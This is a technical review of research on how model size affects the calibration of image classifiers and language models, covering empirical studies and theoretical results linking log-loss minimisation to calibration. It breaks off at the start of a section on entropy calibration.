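In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared an old image classifier, a five-layer LeNet, with a newer 110-layer ResNet on pictures from 100 classes. The LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. To see how size affected this, they trained one series of ResNets that differed only in depth (the number of layers) and another that differed only in width (the number of filters per layer). ECE rose substantially with size in both series.

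Their explanation starts from log loss, which the networks minimise in training. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the loss further mainly by becoming more confident. Raising the confidence of a correct answer from 0.73 to 0.95 cuts its log loss from 0.31 to 0.05. But if the network is right on only 73% of new images, raising its confidence from 0.73 to 0.95 on all of them increases its average loss from 0.58 to 0.85, counting each answer only as right or wrong. A larger network can fit its training images more closely, so its confidence rises further.

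The training record of a 110-layer ResNet fits this account. Late in training, its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its log loss on the same images got worse, so it became more accurate but its probabilities became less reliable. Guo and colleagues do not claim to have shown that size is the cause, and size was not the only factor, since networks trained with less weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, also had higher ECE. Language models see most of their pretraining text only once or a few times, so they have less chance to become overconfident about examples they have already fitted.

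By 2021 the pattern had weakened even for images. Minderer and colleagues evaluated 180 classifiers from 16 families and found that several of the newest families were more accurate and better calibrated than older networks. Within most families, larger models still had slightly higher ECE on ordinary test images, most clearly after temperature scaling had removed any general over- or underconfidence, but the direction of this trend depended on the number of bins. Larger models in most families had lower ECE on images degraded by blur, pixelation and similar damage.

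The amount of pretraining data had no consistent effect on calibration. One network had an ECE of 0.0185 after scaling whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million or 300 million images. Since neither size nor data explained the differences between model families, Minderer and colleagues concluded that architecture was a major influence.

They also asked whether larger models are still worth using despite their slightly worse calibration. In one pair of networks, the larger had an ECE 0.9 points higher but an image classification error rate 8 points lower. They assigned a penalty to each wrong answer and a smaller penalty to each refusal to answer. The larger network had the lower overall penalty at every refusal rate up to 70%.

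### Lettered options

Kadavath and colleagues tested four base language models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, each trained on 850 billion tokens. They used every multiple-choice task in BIG-Bench, a large collaborative benchmark, along with MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions), QuALITY (reading comprehension) and LogiQA (logical reasoning). Calibration improved with size in almost all cases. The largest models were well calibrated even on LogiQA, which was difficult for them, and on TruthfulQA, which was designed to mislead such models.

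These results depend on the lettered format, in which the model answers with a single letter. Calibration was worse in BIG-Bench's default format, where the options have no letters and the model has to write out its answer in full. This is probably because the model can divide its probability among several wordings of the same answer, as in the Paris example.

Placing five solved examples before the question improved calibration. Including a "none of the above" option harmed calibration even in the 52-billion-parameter model, which chose that option too rarely, and giving it 20 solved examples did not help. The improvement with size therefore applies to questions that list concrete options, and it may not hold when the model must judge whether any of them is right.

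A true-or-false version of BIG-Bench tests something closer to that judgement. The model saw one proposed answer at a time, either correct or a randomly chosen wrong one, and gave the probability that it was true. Calibration again improved with size. The largest model was well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. This overconfidence would affect a user who acts only on near-certain answers.

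Kadavath and colleagues computed ECE from the top answer alone, using ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, but their reliability diagrams include the probabilities of all the options. They report that counting only the top answer gives a larger error, so the diagrams make the models look somewhat better calibrated than the ECE does.

Accuracy also rose with size, so better calibration could have been just a by-product of getting more questions right. Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and ECE across the BIG-Bench tasks, which is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. However, a comparison between tasks cannot show whether higher accuracy explains the better calibration of larger models. The evidence also comes from only four model sizes, all from one developer using one training method.

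### Eight sizes of Pythia

Pythia is a family of open base models made for research. All of them were trained on the same text in the same order, so differences between them are easier to attribute to size. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured ECE with ten bins for eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on three tasks. The effect of size on calibration differed by task.

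The first task was ordinary next-token prediction on 100,000 samples of held-out text from the same collection the models trained on. All eight models had an ECE below 10 points, with little difference between the smallest and the largest. The second task was to predict the first token of a named person, place or thing in Wikipedia text, which usually requires the model to have learned a fact. Here both accuracy and calibration improved more clearly with size.

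The third task was MMLU, with five solved examples before each question. ECE fell steadily as the models grew, but accuracy hardly changed, staying only slightly above the 25% expected by chance with four options. The larger models' confidences were also lower and spanned a narrower range. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the larger models, though still unable to answer the questions, may be more aware of their own limits.

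The fall in ECE with model size on MMLU is real, but it is weak evidence that larger models are better at telling which questions they can answer. ECE would fall in the same way if larger models merely spread their probability more evenly over the four letters. When a model is right about 25% of the time at every level of confidence, its ECE is roughly its average confidence minus 25 points. Such a model has an ECE of about 20 points if its confidence averages 45%, and about 5 points if it averages 30%. A better ability to tell which questions it can answer would appear as better discrimination, which ECE does not measure.

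Zhu and colleagues also followed the 1.4-billion-parameter model through its training. Its next-token ECE dropped very early and then stayed low, while its accuracy kept rising. A model can therefore be well calibrated on next tokens long before it is good at predicting them, which helps explain why size matters so little on that task. If a partly trained model can be calibrated, a small one probably can be too.

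Zhu and colleagues repeated the size comparison on four other model families. ECE fell steadily with size in LLaMA-2, OPT and FLAN-T5. The original LLaMA had outliers, which led them to suggest that factors other than size can affect the trend.

### Exceptions within and between families

Yang, Dan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs*, reported that calibration improved with size, and contrasted this with Guo and colleagues' result for ResNets. They trained each model further to answer English questions about a given passage, then tested it in English and other languages. Their figures support the claim for only one of the two families they compared on MLQA, a test in seven languages. The other family, XLM-R, became worse calibrated with size on all three of their tests.

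| Family and test | Parameters | Exactly right (%) | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R on XQuAD | 125M → 355M | 54.9 → 56.0 | 12.4 → 21.6 |
| XLM-R on TyDiQA | 125M → 355M | 50.0 → 56.9 | 14.8 → 20.3 |
| XLM-R on MLQA | 125M → 355M | 39.0 → 43.9 | 25.0 → 26.9 |
| mT5 on MLQA | 300M → 1.2B | 28.9 → 45.7 | 33.8 → 27.4 |

XQuAD has more than 14,000 test questions, so the choice of questions is not a plausible explanation for a rise of 9 points. Something in the further training might explain it. XLM-R went through its 87,600 English examples three times, which is closer to the repeated training of an image classifier than to pretraining. But mT5 went through them five times and still improved with size, so repetition cannot be the full explanation. The two families also obtain their confidences differently, since XLM-R scores passages of text as possible answers, while mT5 writes an answer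 token by token. The table does show that a larger model can be more accurate and much worse calibrated once further training has altered its probabilities.

Comparisons between families are even less reliable. *LITCAB* (Liu, Khalifa and Wang, 2023) measured the calibration of seven open models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, using the length-normalised probability of each answer as its confidence. On questions with short answers, larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones from the same family. But GPT-2 XL, with only 1.5 billion parameters, tended to be better calibrated than much larger and more capable models from other families. Someone who plotted ECE against size for all seven models together could easily conclude that increasing a model's size worsens its calibration.

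### Next-token error on recent text

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measured next-token calibration much more finely in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, a paper mainly about ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. Part of their argument treats a model's avoidable log loss as a measure of what it has failed to learn. This holds only if the model is calibrated, so they tested whether dozens of open base models were.

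Ravanbakhsh and colleagues took 96 English documents from an August 2026 web crawl because models were unlikely to have seen such recent pages in training, though some may contain older text. Each model read up to 1,024 tokens of a document. The first 64 served only as context, and the model predicted every token after that, which gave about 90,000 predictions per model. For the Pythia and Qwen models, they then calculated ECE from the most likely token at each position, using 15 equal-width bins.

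| Family | Dense models tested | Sizes | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 10 | 14M to 12B | 0.44 to 1.64 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 0.5B to 72B | 0.57 to 1.33 |
| Qwen3 | 5 | 0.6B to 14B | 0.63 to 0.91 |

All 22 dense models had calibration errors of at most 1.7 points on this measure, and the one sparse Qwen3 model's error was within the range of the dense Qwen3 models. These errors are much smaller than the gaps of 25 points or more between some chat models' stated confidence and their token probabilities.

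In the Qwen2.5 family, ECE fell by 0.76 points between the 0.5-billion and 72-billion-parameter models. To see how much this depended on the choice of texts, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues resampled the 96 documents 1,000 times and recalculated the fall, which gave a 95% range of 0.40 to 0.95 points. The fall of 0.76 equals the difference between the family's highest and lowest ECE, so the smallest model must have had the highest, about 1.33 points, and the largest model the lowest, about 0.57.

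Nearly all of the improvement came by 14 billion parameters. ECE fell by 0.69 points, to about 0.64, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, but by only 0.07 from 14 billion to 72 billion. The range for the second change runs from a fall of 0.29 to a rise of 0.16, so it is not distinguishable from zero. The evidence of a fall is weaker for the Qwen3 family, whose ECE dropped by 0.25 points between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters, with a range from a fall of 0.42 to a rise of 0.11. For Pythia, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the range of ECE but not the value for each size, so those figures don't show whether ECE rose or fell with size.

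Part of the remaining error probably comes from the way ECE is measured. If 90,000 predictions are spread evenly over 15 bins, each bin holds 6,000, and by the arithmetic of the previous section a perfectly calibrated model would still have an ECE of about 0.4 points. The best Pythia model, at 0.44, is almost at that level, and the largest Qwen2.5 model, at 0.57, is not far above it. ECE therefore has little room to fall, even if larger models are better calibrated.

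### How much log loss a correction saves

Because ECE covers only the most likely token, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added a test based on log loss. Suppose a model often gives its top token a probability of 0.80, but that token follows only 75% of the time. Changing every such 0.80 to 0.75 would lower the log loss without adding any information about the text. If the model were already calibrated, no correction of this kind could lower the loss on average. The reduction in loss from a correction is therefore a sign of miscalibration.

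In symbols, let $q$ be the model's distribution over the next token, $c(q)$ the actual distribution of next tokens in all the places where the model predicts $q$, and $a(q)$ the corrected distribution. The saving is

$$L(q)-L(a(q))=\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(c(q)\,\|\,q\bigr)-\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(c(q)\,\|\,a(q)\bigr),$$

where $L$ is average log loss and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from predicting one distribution when outcomes follow another. The first term on the right is the model's calibration error, and the second is the part that the correction fails to remove. The second term is never negative, so the saving can be smaller than the calibration error but not larger. A large saving proves that a model is miscalibrated, whereas a small one may mean only that the correction was a poor one.

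The reduction in log loss also grows roughly with the square of the gap. Correcting 0.80 to 0.75 in the example lowers the log loss by 0.0074. If the model had assigned 0.76, the correction would lower it by only 0.0003, about one twenty-seventh as much. Models whose probabilities are off by about one percentage point should therefore gain very little from correction.

The simplest correction changes only the probability $p$ of the top token, using two fitted numbers, $a$ and $b$:

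$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}=a\log\frac{p}{1-p}+b.$$

The other tokens share the remaining probability in the same proportions as before. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted $a$ and $b$ on half of the documents, measured the saving on the other half, then swapped the halves. A correction that fits only the quirks of one half tends to fail on the other, so the measured saving can be negative.

They also tried corrections that can change the whole distribution. One gives every token in the vocabulary its own adjustment. Another is a small neural network that takes the model's full list of probabilities as input, but not the text. The table gives the savings in thousandths of a bit per byte, where a byte is about one character of English.

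| Model | Saving from correcting the top token | Saving from the neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 14M | 0.226 | 1.975 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.131 | 0.354 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.310 | 0.570 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.174 | 0.198 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.034 | 0.145 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.007 | 0.116 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.054 | 0.143 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.021 | 0.129 |
| Delphi 447M | 0.133 | 2.123 |
| Delphi 9.7B | −0.019 | 0.409 |

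Across 45 open models, no correction saved as much as 0.34% of a model's log loss. Increasing model size reduced the loss far more, from 1.28 bits per byte for the 14-million-parameter Pythia to about 0.70 for the 12-billion-parameter one. Almost all of a larger model's improvement in log loss therefore comes from better prediction of the text rather than better calibration.

As Qwen2.5 models grew, the saving from correcting the top token fell from 0.174 to 0.007. The saving from the neural network fell much less, which suggests that most of the improvement was in the top token's probability. In Qwen3, the saving from the neural network was about as large at 14 billion parameters as at 0.6 billion, and smaller at some sizes in between.

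The trend is smoothest in Delphi, a family of open models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested at eleven sizes from 447 million to 9.7 billion parameters. The saving from the neural network fell at each of the ten steps up in size. But the larger Delphi models also trained on far more text, with totals ranging from about 1 billion to 160 billion tokens across the family, so these results cannot separate the effect of size from that of data.

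In Pythia, the saving from the neural network fell with size up to 2.8 billion parameters, then rose at 6.9 billion and again at 12 billion. The 95% ranges for 2.8 billion (0.23 to 0.48) and 12 billion (0.39 to 0.76) overlap, so this result alone is weak evidence of a rise. But the savings from the simpler corrections rose over the same sizes, and the saving from correcting the top token was larger for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia than for any of the other 44 models. All these tests used the same documents and the same copy of each model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Every Pythia model was trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so the amount of text can't explain the rise, though the larger models had fewer tokens per parameter.

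Small models trained by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues help separate the effect of size from that of data. These models predict one byte at a time, and with only 256 possible bytes, a flexible correction is much easier to fit. Three of them trained on roughly similar amounts of text, between about 160 and 220 million bytes. A neural-network correction saved 7.2 thousandths of a bit per byte for the model with 0.8 million parameters, 3.5 for the one with 2.7 million and 1.4 for the one with 6.3 million. The smallest model trained on the most text and still gained the most from correction, so size itself appears to have improved calibration here. It is unclear whether this holds for models a thousand times larger.

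An earlier attempt on Pythia shows that the measured saving depends heavily on the correction method. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues first used a larger neural network with fewer safeguards against overfitting, and it made the log loss much worse on four of seven models. When they used a separate set of texts to decide whether to apply the network at all, they left the 70-million-parameter model's probabilities unchanged, for a saving of zero. The later network saved 1.8 thousandths of a bit per byte on the same model, and the token-by-token adjustment saved 3.6. From the first attempt alone, one might have concluded that the model was perfectly calibrated.

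### Low error, falling error and the largest models

"Larger models are better calibrated" can mean that large models have low calibration error, that this error falls as models grow, or that it is still falling at the largest sizes. Some of these claims have much stronger evidence than others.

There is good evidence that large base models have low calibration error. Every dense Pythia and Qwen model has low error on next tokens in recent text, and the 52-billion-parameter model that Kadavath and colleagues tested has low error on lettered multiple-choice questions. The next-token results don't show that size improves calibration, however, because the small models also have low error. Even a 14-million-parameter Pythia, which is a very poor language model, has a next-token ECE of no more than 1.64 points.

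Whether calibration error falls with model size depends on the task. It generally falls on multiple-choice questions and factual tokens, although some of the fall on MLQA-style and exam questions involves models that were altered by further training or were answering at close to chance. On next tokens, the fall is clear in Qwen2.5 and uncertain in Qwen3. It is also small, at three quarters of a point for a model with about 145 times as many parameters.

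No one has shown that the fall continues at the largest sizes. The most direct test compares the 14-billion and 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, and its result is compatible with a further fall, no change or a slight rise. Pythia's savings rise at the top of its range, but that range ends at 12 billion parameters, where Qwen2.5 was still improving or had only just stopped. The 95% range for the change between the two Qwen2.5 models extends about 0.23 points to either side of the estimate, and it would shrink with the square root of the number of documents. If the true change is the 0.07 points that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured, distinguishing it from zero would take about nine times as many documents, or nearly 900.

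## Why pretraining produces calibrated answers, and whether size matters

Even very small base models have low calibration error on next tokens, so calibration probably comes from something pretraining does at every size. The leading explanation is that if a model's confidence were systematically wrong, a simple adjustment would lower its log loss, and training to minimise that loss should already have made the adjustment. Nakkiran and colleagues extended this argument from single tokens to whole answers and used it to predict which models would be calibrated on open-ended questions. Their theory does not explicitly include model size, and they found no effect of size in their tests.

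### The cost of saying 70% and being right 60% of the time

Suppose a model gives 70% confidence to each of a large set of answers, but only 60% of them are right. Counting each answer only as right or wrong, its average log loss is

$$-0.6\ln 0.7-0.4\ln 0.3=0.214+0.482=0.696.$$

If it gave 60% confidence to the same answers, its loss would be

$$-0.6\ln 0.6-0.4\ln 0.4=0.306+0.367=0.673.$$

Lowering the assigned probability from 70% to 60% reduces log loss by about 0.023 nats per answer on average, a nat being the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural. The loss rises by 0.154 nats on each right answer and falls by 0.288 on each wrong one. The model can achieve this reduction without identifying which answers are wrong, just by assigning 60% wherever it used to assign 70%.

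The loss a model can save by correcting its confidence shrinks roughly with the square of the gap between confidence and accuracy. A model that assigns 61% confidence to answers that are right 60% of the time could save only 0.0002 nats per answer. On this argument, training should leave a small calibration error.

### When minimising the loss is enough

Log loss is strictly proper, so the best possible predictor is calibrated. Many real models are also calibrated, though none comes close to the best possible predictor. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) showed in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a much weaker condition is enough. For yes-or-no outcomes, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its probabilities can lower its expected loss. They call this local optimality, because it compares the predictor only with versions of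 itself whose probabilities have been adjusted by such a function.

If an event happens 60% of the time when a predictor gives it a 70% probability, relabelling those predictions as 60% lowers the loss. If it happens 70% of the time, no relabelling helps. A forecaster who always gives the base rate is therefore calibrated, although a better-informed forecaster might achieve a much lower loss.

Minimising the loss does not guarantee calibration if the model is too simple to correct its miscalibration. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve. Half the cases have outcome 0 and inputs spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the other half have outcome 1 and inputs spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of outcome 1 is therefore 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. No S-curve can match these steps, and the one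 with the lowest log loss is badly miscalibrated. A constant forecast of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated but have a higher loss.

A deep network can avoid this problem because a few extra layers can compute a smooth correction. If this correction would noticeably lower the loss of a leading model, its developers could add the layers and retrain. Gradient descent may also find the correction without extra layers, though Błasiok and colleagues describe that idea as informal and speculative.

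Real networks are only approximately optimal, so the useful result relates the size of the calibration error to the size of the possible saving. Let $s$ be the smooth calibration error, a relative of ECE that doesn't jump when predictions barely change, and let $G$ be the most that a gradual correction to the model's log-odds could save. For log loss, Błasiok and colleagues proved that

$$2s^2\le G\le 4s.$$

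In the 70% example, $s$ is 0.1 and $G$ is 0.023, just above the lower limit of 0.02. The inequality also implies that if no gradual correction can save more than 0.0002 nats, the smooth calibration error is at most one percentage point. This supports Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' use of savings in log loss to detect miscalibration.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) contains a narrower version of the argument. If multiplying all the probabilities above one threshold by a common factor close to 1 would lower the loss, training has not reached even a local minimum. This checks calibration only at that threshold, whereas ECE covers every level of confidence. One consequence, according to the paper, is that a base model that never made errors would have to be miscalibrated.

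### From single tokens to whole answers

A classifier outputs its confidence as a number that a correction can change directly, but a language model's confidence that the answer is Paris is spread over many wordings. To lower that confidence from 70% to 60%, the model must multiply the probability of every response that means Paris by 6/7 and the probability of every other response by 4/3. This reduces the average loss by the same 0.023 nats per answer.

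Nakkiran and colleagues proved that calibration and local optimality are also equivalent in this setting. For any rule that sorts responses into groups, the model's confidence in its most probable group is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind lowers the log loss on whole responses. The size of the correction may depend only on the model's confidence in that group. They also proved that a model is close to calibrated if and only if it is close to locally optimal.

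This theorem gives a condition equivalent to calibration, but it doesn't prove that pretraining achieves calibration. The full argument has three steps, and only the last is fully proved.

| Link in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| If a model can predict the distribution of its own answers, the correction is easy to learn | Conjectured. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a small circuit could then compute the correction, not that training would find it |
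| If the correction is easy to learn, pretraining has already made it | Conjectured, with a proof of a related result about network size |
| If no such correction lowers the loss, the answers are calibrated | Proved, in both directions |

The second link also assumes that the test questions resemble part of the pretraining text. A model could be overconfident on arithmetic and underconfident on trivia, yet calibrated on the two together. To be calibrated on each, it has to distinguish them and correct its confidence separately, which should be easy when the questions look so different. Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite misconceptions common in human writing. Kadavath and colleagues nevertheless found that their largest models were well calibrated on it with lettered answer options. The theory allows this result but does not explain it.

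### Predicting an answer before writing it

Most of the theory's predictions come from a condition in the first link. A language model writes one token at a time, so it has to begin any correction with the first token, before it has given an answer. It can do this only if it can predict which answers each possible opening will lead to.

Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia can open its answer with "Canberra", with "Sydney", or with a sentence that begins with "The". Across all these openings, it answers Canberra 70% of the time, but it is right on only 60% of the questions where it has that much confidence. Correcting its confidence from 70% to 60% multiplies the odds of its favoured answer by $r=(0.6/0.4)/(0.7/0.3)\approx 0.64$. If an opening leads to Canberra with probability $g$, the new probability of that opening is proportional to its old probability times $1-g+rg$.

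| First word | Old probability | Chance that the answer is Canberra | New probability | New chance that the answer is Canberra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.300 | 100% | 0.257 | 100% |
| The | 0.500 | 80% | 0.476 | 72% |
| Sydney | 0.200 | 0% | 0.267 | 0% |

The new probabilities give Canberra a total of 60%. The model can calculate them from its overall confidence of 70% and the value of $g$ for each opening, without information about whether Canberra is correct. The condition requires only that the model can predict its own answers, which is much easier than getting them right, so a small model may well meet it.

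It seems likely that a model can predict the distribution of its own answers to a short factual question before it answers. This is much less likely when the model solves a hard mathematics problem by chain-of-thought, writing out its reasoning before the answer. The model needs the reasoning because it cannot produce the answer immediately, and for the same reason it cannot predict the distribution of its final answers from the question alone. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect calibration after a chain of thought. It also gives no reason to expect calibration in models trained to maximise a reward, because it depends on a proper loss such as log loss.

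### More than 650 evaluations

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. The four sets of open-ended questions were GSM8K (school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mainly competition mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (facts chosen to be hard for OpenAI's models). They asked base and post-trained models to answer in a word or phrase, in a sentence or, on the mathematics questions, after a chain of thought. Every prompt included five worked examples.

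Confidence was the share of 50 responses to a question that gave the most common answer. Each question set contributed up to 10,000 questions. Calibration error was measured with SmoothECE at a fixed width of 0.05, which makes it behave much like ECE with 20 bins.

Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including some with fewer than a billion parameters. This was true whether they answered with a phrase or a sentence. Because developers rarely publish full details of training, Nakkiran and colleagues used accuracy as a stand-in for scale. They found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error among base models giving direct answers.

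Chain-of-thought made base models underconfident on both mathematics sets. On GSM8K, the most common final answer was almost always right, but it often had only a modest share of the samples. If 60% of the samples agree on the right answer and the rest scatter, the confidence is only 0.6 even though the chosen answer is correct. The same base models were calibrated when they answered the same kinds of question immediately, so mathematics itself did not cause the underconfidence. The theory predicted that calibration might fail, but not in which direction.

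Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. A comparison of three models from the Mistral-7B family helps show which part of post-training is responsible. The first was the base model. The second had gone through supervised fine-tuning, which minimises log loss on example responses. The third had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the responses that raters prefer and does not use a proper loss. The DPO model was much worse calibrated than the other two, as the theory would suggest, though this is a single family of models. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also found base models better calibrated than their post-trained versions on TriviaQA when confidence was measured by average token probability.

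The most direct test of the theory is whether a model that can predict its own answers is also calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues tested five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra parameters, on GSM8K to produce the model's own final answers, right or wrong, directly from the question. They then measured how much the adapter's answer distribution differed from the model's on 2,000 new questions. They did this for each of the three response styles, which gave 15 cases.

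Calibration error was low when a model's answers were easy to predict and high when they were hard to predict. All but one of the hard cases used chains of thought, so the correlation largely reflects the difference between reasoning and answering directly. The exception was the 0.5-billion-parameter model answering in full sentences, which was poorly calibrated even though it answered directly. A very small model may therefore fail to meet the condition on some tasks, and calibration could then improve with size until the model is large enough to meet it. One case out of 15 is too little to establish this pattern.

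### Calibration on training data and on new data

The image classifiers that Guo and colleagues tested were also trained to minimise log loss, yet they were badly overconfident. The argument still holds for them, but only on their training data. Training corrects a network's probabilities where doing so lowers the training loss. Calibration on new data requires that no further correction would lower the loss on that data, and the two losses can be very different after many passes over a small dataset.

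In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) separated calibration error on training data from the difference between that error and the error on new data. The error on new data can be no larger than the sum of the two. The researchers trained networks to tell cars from trucks in synthetic images. One network saw the same 10,000 images 100 times, while another saw a million different images once each.

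Both networks ended with an ECE near zero on their training images. The network trained on fresh images also had an ECE near zero on test images. The one trained on repeated images was well calibrated at first, with a test ECE below 5 points even while it got more than 20% of test images wrong. After roughly 1,000 batches, its test ECE began to climb, ending close to its test error rate. A network that has fitted every training label becomes almost 100% confident about new images too, so if it is wrong on 8% of them, its ECE is about 8 points.

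In experiments by Carrell and colleagues, the difference in ECE between training and test images was never larger than the difference in error rate across several architectures, though they don't present this as a law. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) reports a similar gap on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, where one training method brought training ECE almost to zero while test ECE stayed high.

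Because language models rarely see the same pretraining text twice, lowering their training loss also lowers their test loss. Nakkiran and colleagues add that language-model developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, whereas developers of image classifiers have usually watched the error rate.

Larger language models should therefore not be more overconfident than smaller ones, as was the case with older image classifiers, unless they are trained with many passes over a small collection of text.

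### What network size contributes

The second link in the argument, that pretraining has already made any easy correction, is where size might matter. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, studied a stronger property than calibration. A predictor is multicalibrated if it is calibrated within many groups of cases as well as overall. To define the groups, they use a second, smaller network as an auditor. It looks at the input $x$ and the prediction $f(x)$ and returns a weight $c$ between −1 and 1. The predictor passes with tolerance $\gamma$ if, for every auditor with $k$ nodes,

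$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[c\,(y-f(x))]\bigr|\le\gamma.$$

If an auditor finds a larger error, one can attach it to the predictor and use its output as a correction. The combined network has $k+2$ more nodes and a lower loss. So if a network with $n$ nodes is miscalibrated and yet has the lowest loss possible for its size, a slightly larger network must be able to do noticeably better. Let $L_n$ be the lowest squared error that any network with $n$ nodes can reach, and suppose the model is within $\varepsilon$ of it. The proof then gives

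$$\gamma^2\le \varepsilon+L_n-L_{n+k+2}.$$

The squared error lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as networks grow, so it cannot drop sharply at many sizes. For any $\alpha$ above zero, the drop is larger than $\alpha$ at no more than $(k+2)/\alpha$ network sizes $n$. At every other size, a network that minimises the loss is multicalibrated to within $\sqrt{\alpha+\varepsilon}$. With auditors of $k=1{,}000$ nodes, a tolerance of 0.1 and perfect minimisation ($\varepsilon=0$), the guarantee can fail at no more than 100,200 sizes, or about 1% of all sizes up to 10 million nodes.

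According to this result, calibration depends on how much a slightly larger network could reduce the loss, so a small model can predict poorly and still be calibrated if adding a few nodes would barely help. Returns to size usually diminish, so the guarantee tends to tighten as networks grow. Larger networks can also pass checks by larger auditors, which can pick out more specialised groups of cases. Size may therefore help most with calibration on narrow kinds of question.

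The theorem supports few conclusions about any particular language model. It assumes unlimited data and a network whose loss is close to the lowest possible for its size, and it doesn't show that gradient descent finds such a network. Błasiok and colleagues themselves call the setting highly unrealistic.

The length of the answer may matter as well. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, studied recurrent networks, an older design for processing text. They proved that if such a network minimises next-token loss, no test below a chosen size can distinguish the next $k$ tokens it writes from real text. For example, a pattern that appears in 70% of the model's answers but only 60% of real ones would distinguish them, if a small network could detect it. The network size that the proof requires grows with roughly the cube of $k$. This is an upper limit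 on the size needed, and the running time in the proof grows exponentially, but the result suggests that short answers require a much smaller model than long ones.

### Why lettered questions showed a benefit from size

Model size had no effect on calibration for open questions, whereas Kadavath and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues found that calibration improved with size on multiple-choice ones. Differences in what the studies measured do not fully explain the contrast. In the theory, a lettered question is an especially easy case of an open one, because the answer is a single token and the model's next-token probabilities already give the distribution of its answers. The theory therefore implies that even small models should be calibrated on lettered questions.

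One possible reason small models are poorly calibrated on lettered questions is that these questions are rare in pretraining text. The multicalibration guarantee limits a group's calibration error multiplied by the group's share of the data. With a tolerance of 0.001, a group that makes up 1% of the data can still have a gap of 10 percentage points, because correcting it would hardly change the total loss. A larger model may be better at recognising the lettered format and correcting its confidence on it. No one has tested this explanation, and it does not explain why small models are well calibrated on trivia and school mathematics, which also make up a small part of the text.

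The models also differ. Nakkiran and colleagues mostly tested models from 2023 to 2025, and small models from those years were usually trained on far more text than the Pythia models Zhu and colleagues used. If calibration on a format improves with training as well as size, the newer small models may already have achieved most of the possible improvement.

A third possibility is that larger models are slightly better calibrated on open questions, but the results did not show it. Nakkiran and colleagues plotted calibration error against accuracy for many model families together, and differences between families can hide a trend within each one, as happened with GPT-2 XL in an earlier comparison. Accuracy is also an imperfect stand-in for size, since a specialised mathematics model can be much more accurate on GSM8K than a general model with the same number of parameters.

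Their way of measuring confidence is less likely to have hidden an improvement. Wang, Xiao and colleagues point out in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) that choosing the most common answer and measuring its share from the same samples makes the confidence too high on average. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the larger group will average about 56% of 50 samples. Choosing the answer from some of the samples and measuring its share in the others avoids this bias. Weaker models are probably split more often, so the bias would tend to make them look more overconfident and create an apparent benefit from size, unless they were actually underconfident.

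Existing results can't distinguish between these explanations. A better test would use one family of base models trained on the same text and ask each model the same questions with and without lettered options. If calibration improved with size only on the lettered version, the format would be the likely cause. If it improved on both, the pooled comparison probably obscured a trend. If it improved on neither, the earlier gains probably came from the particular models or questions in those studies.

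## Model size and calibration over long generated text

Tests of next-token calibration use human text as the context at every step. When a model generates a long passage, the context includes its own earlier tokens, so a small error at one step can make later steps worse. Entropy calibration measures how much these errors accumulate. By this measure, larger base models are only slightly better calibrated than small ones on prose, but clearly better on code.

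### Uncertainty in the model's own text

The entropy of a distribution is the log loss a model would expect if its own probabilities were right. If it gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the entropy is 0.80 nats. For a prompt $x$, let $\hat p(y\mid x)$ be the probability a model gives to a continuation $y$, and let $p^*$ be the distribution of human continuations. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compare two quantities:

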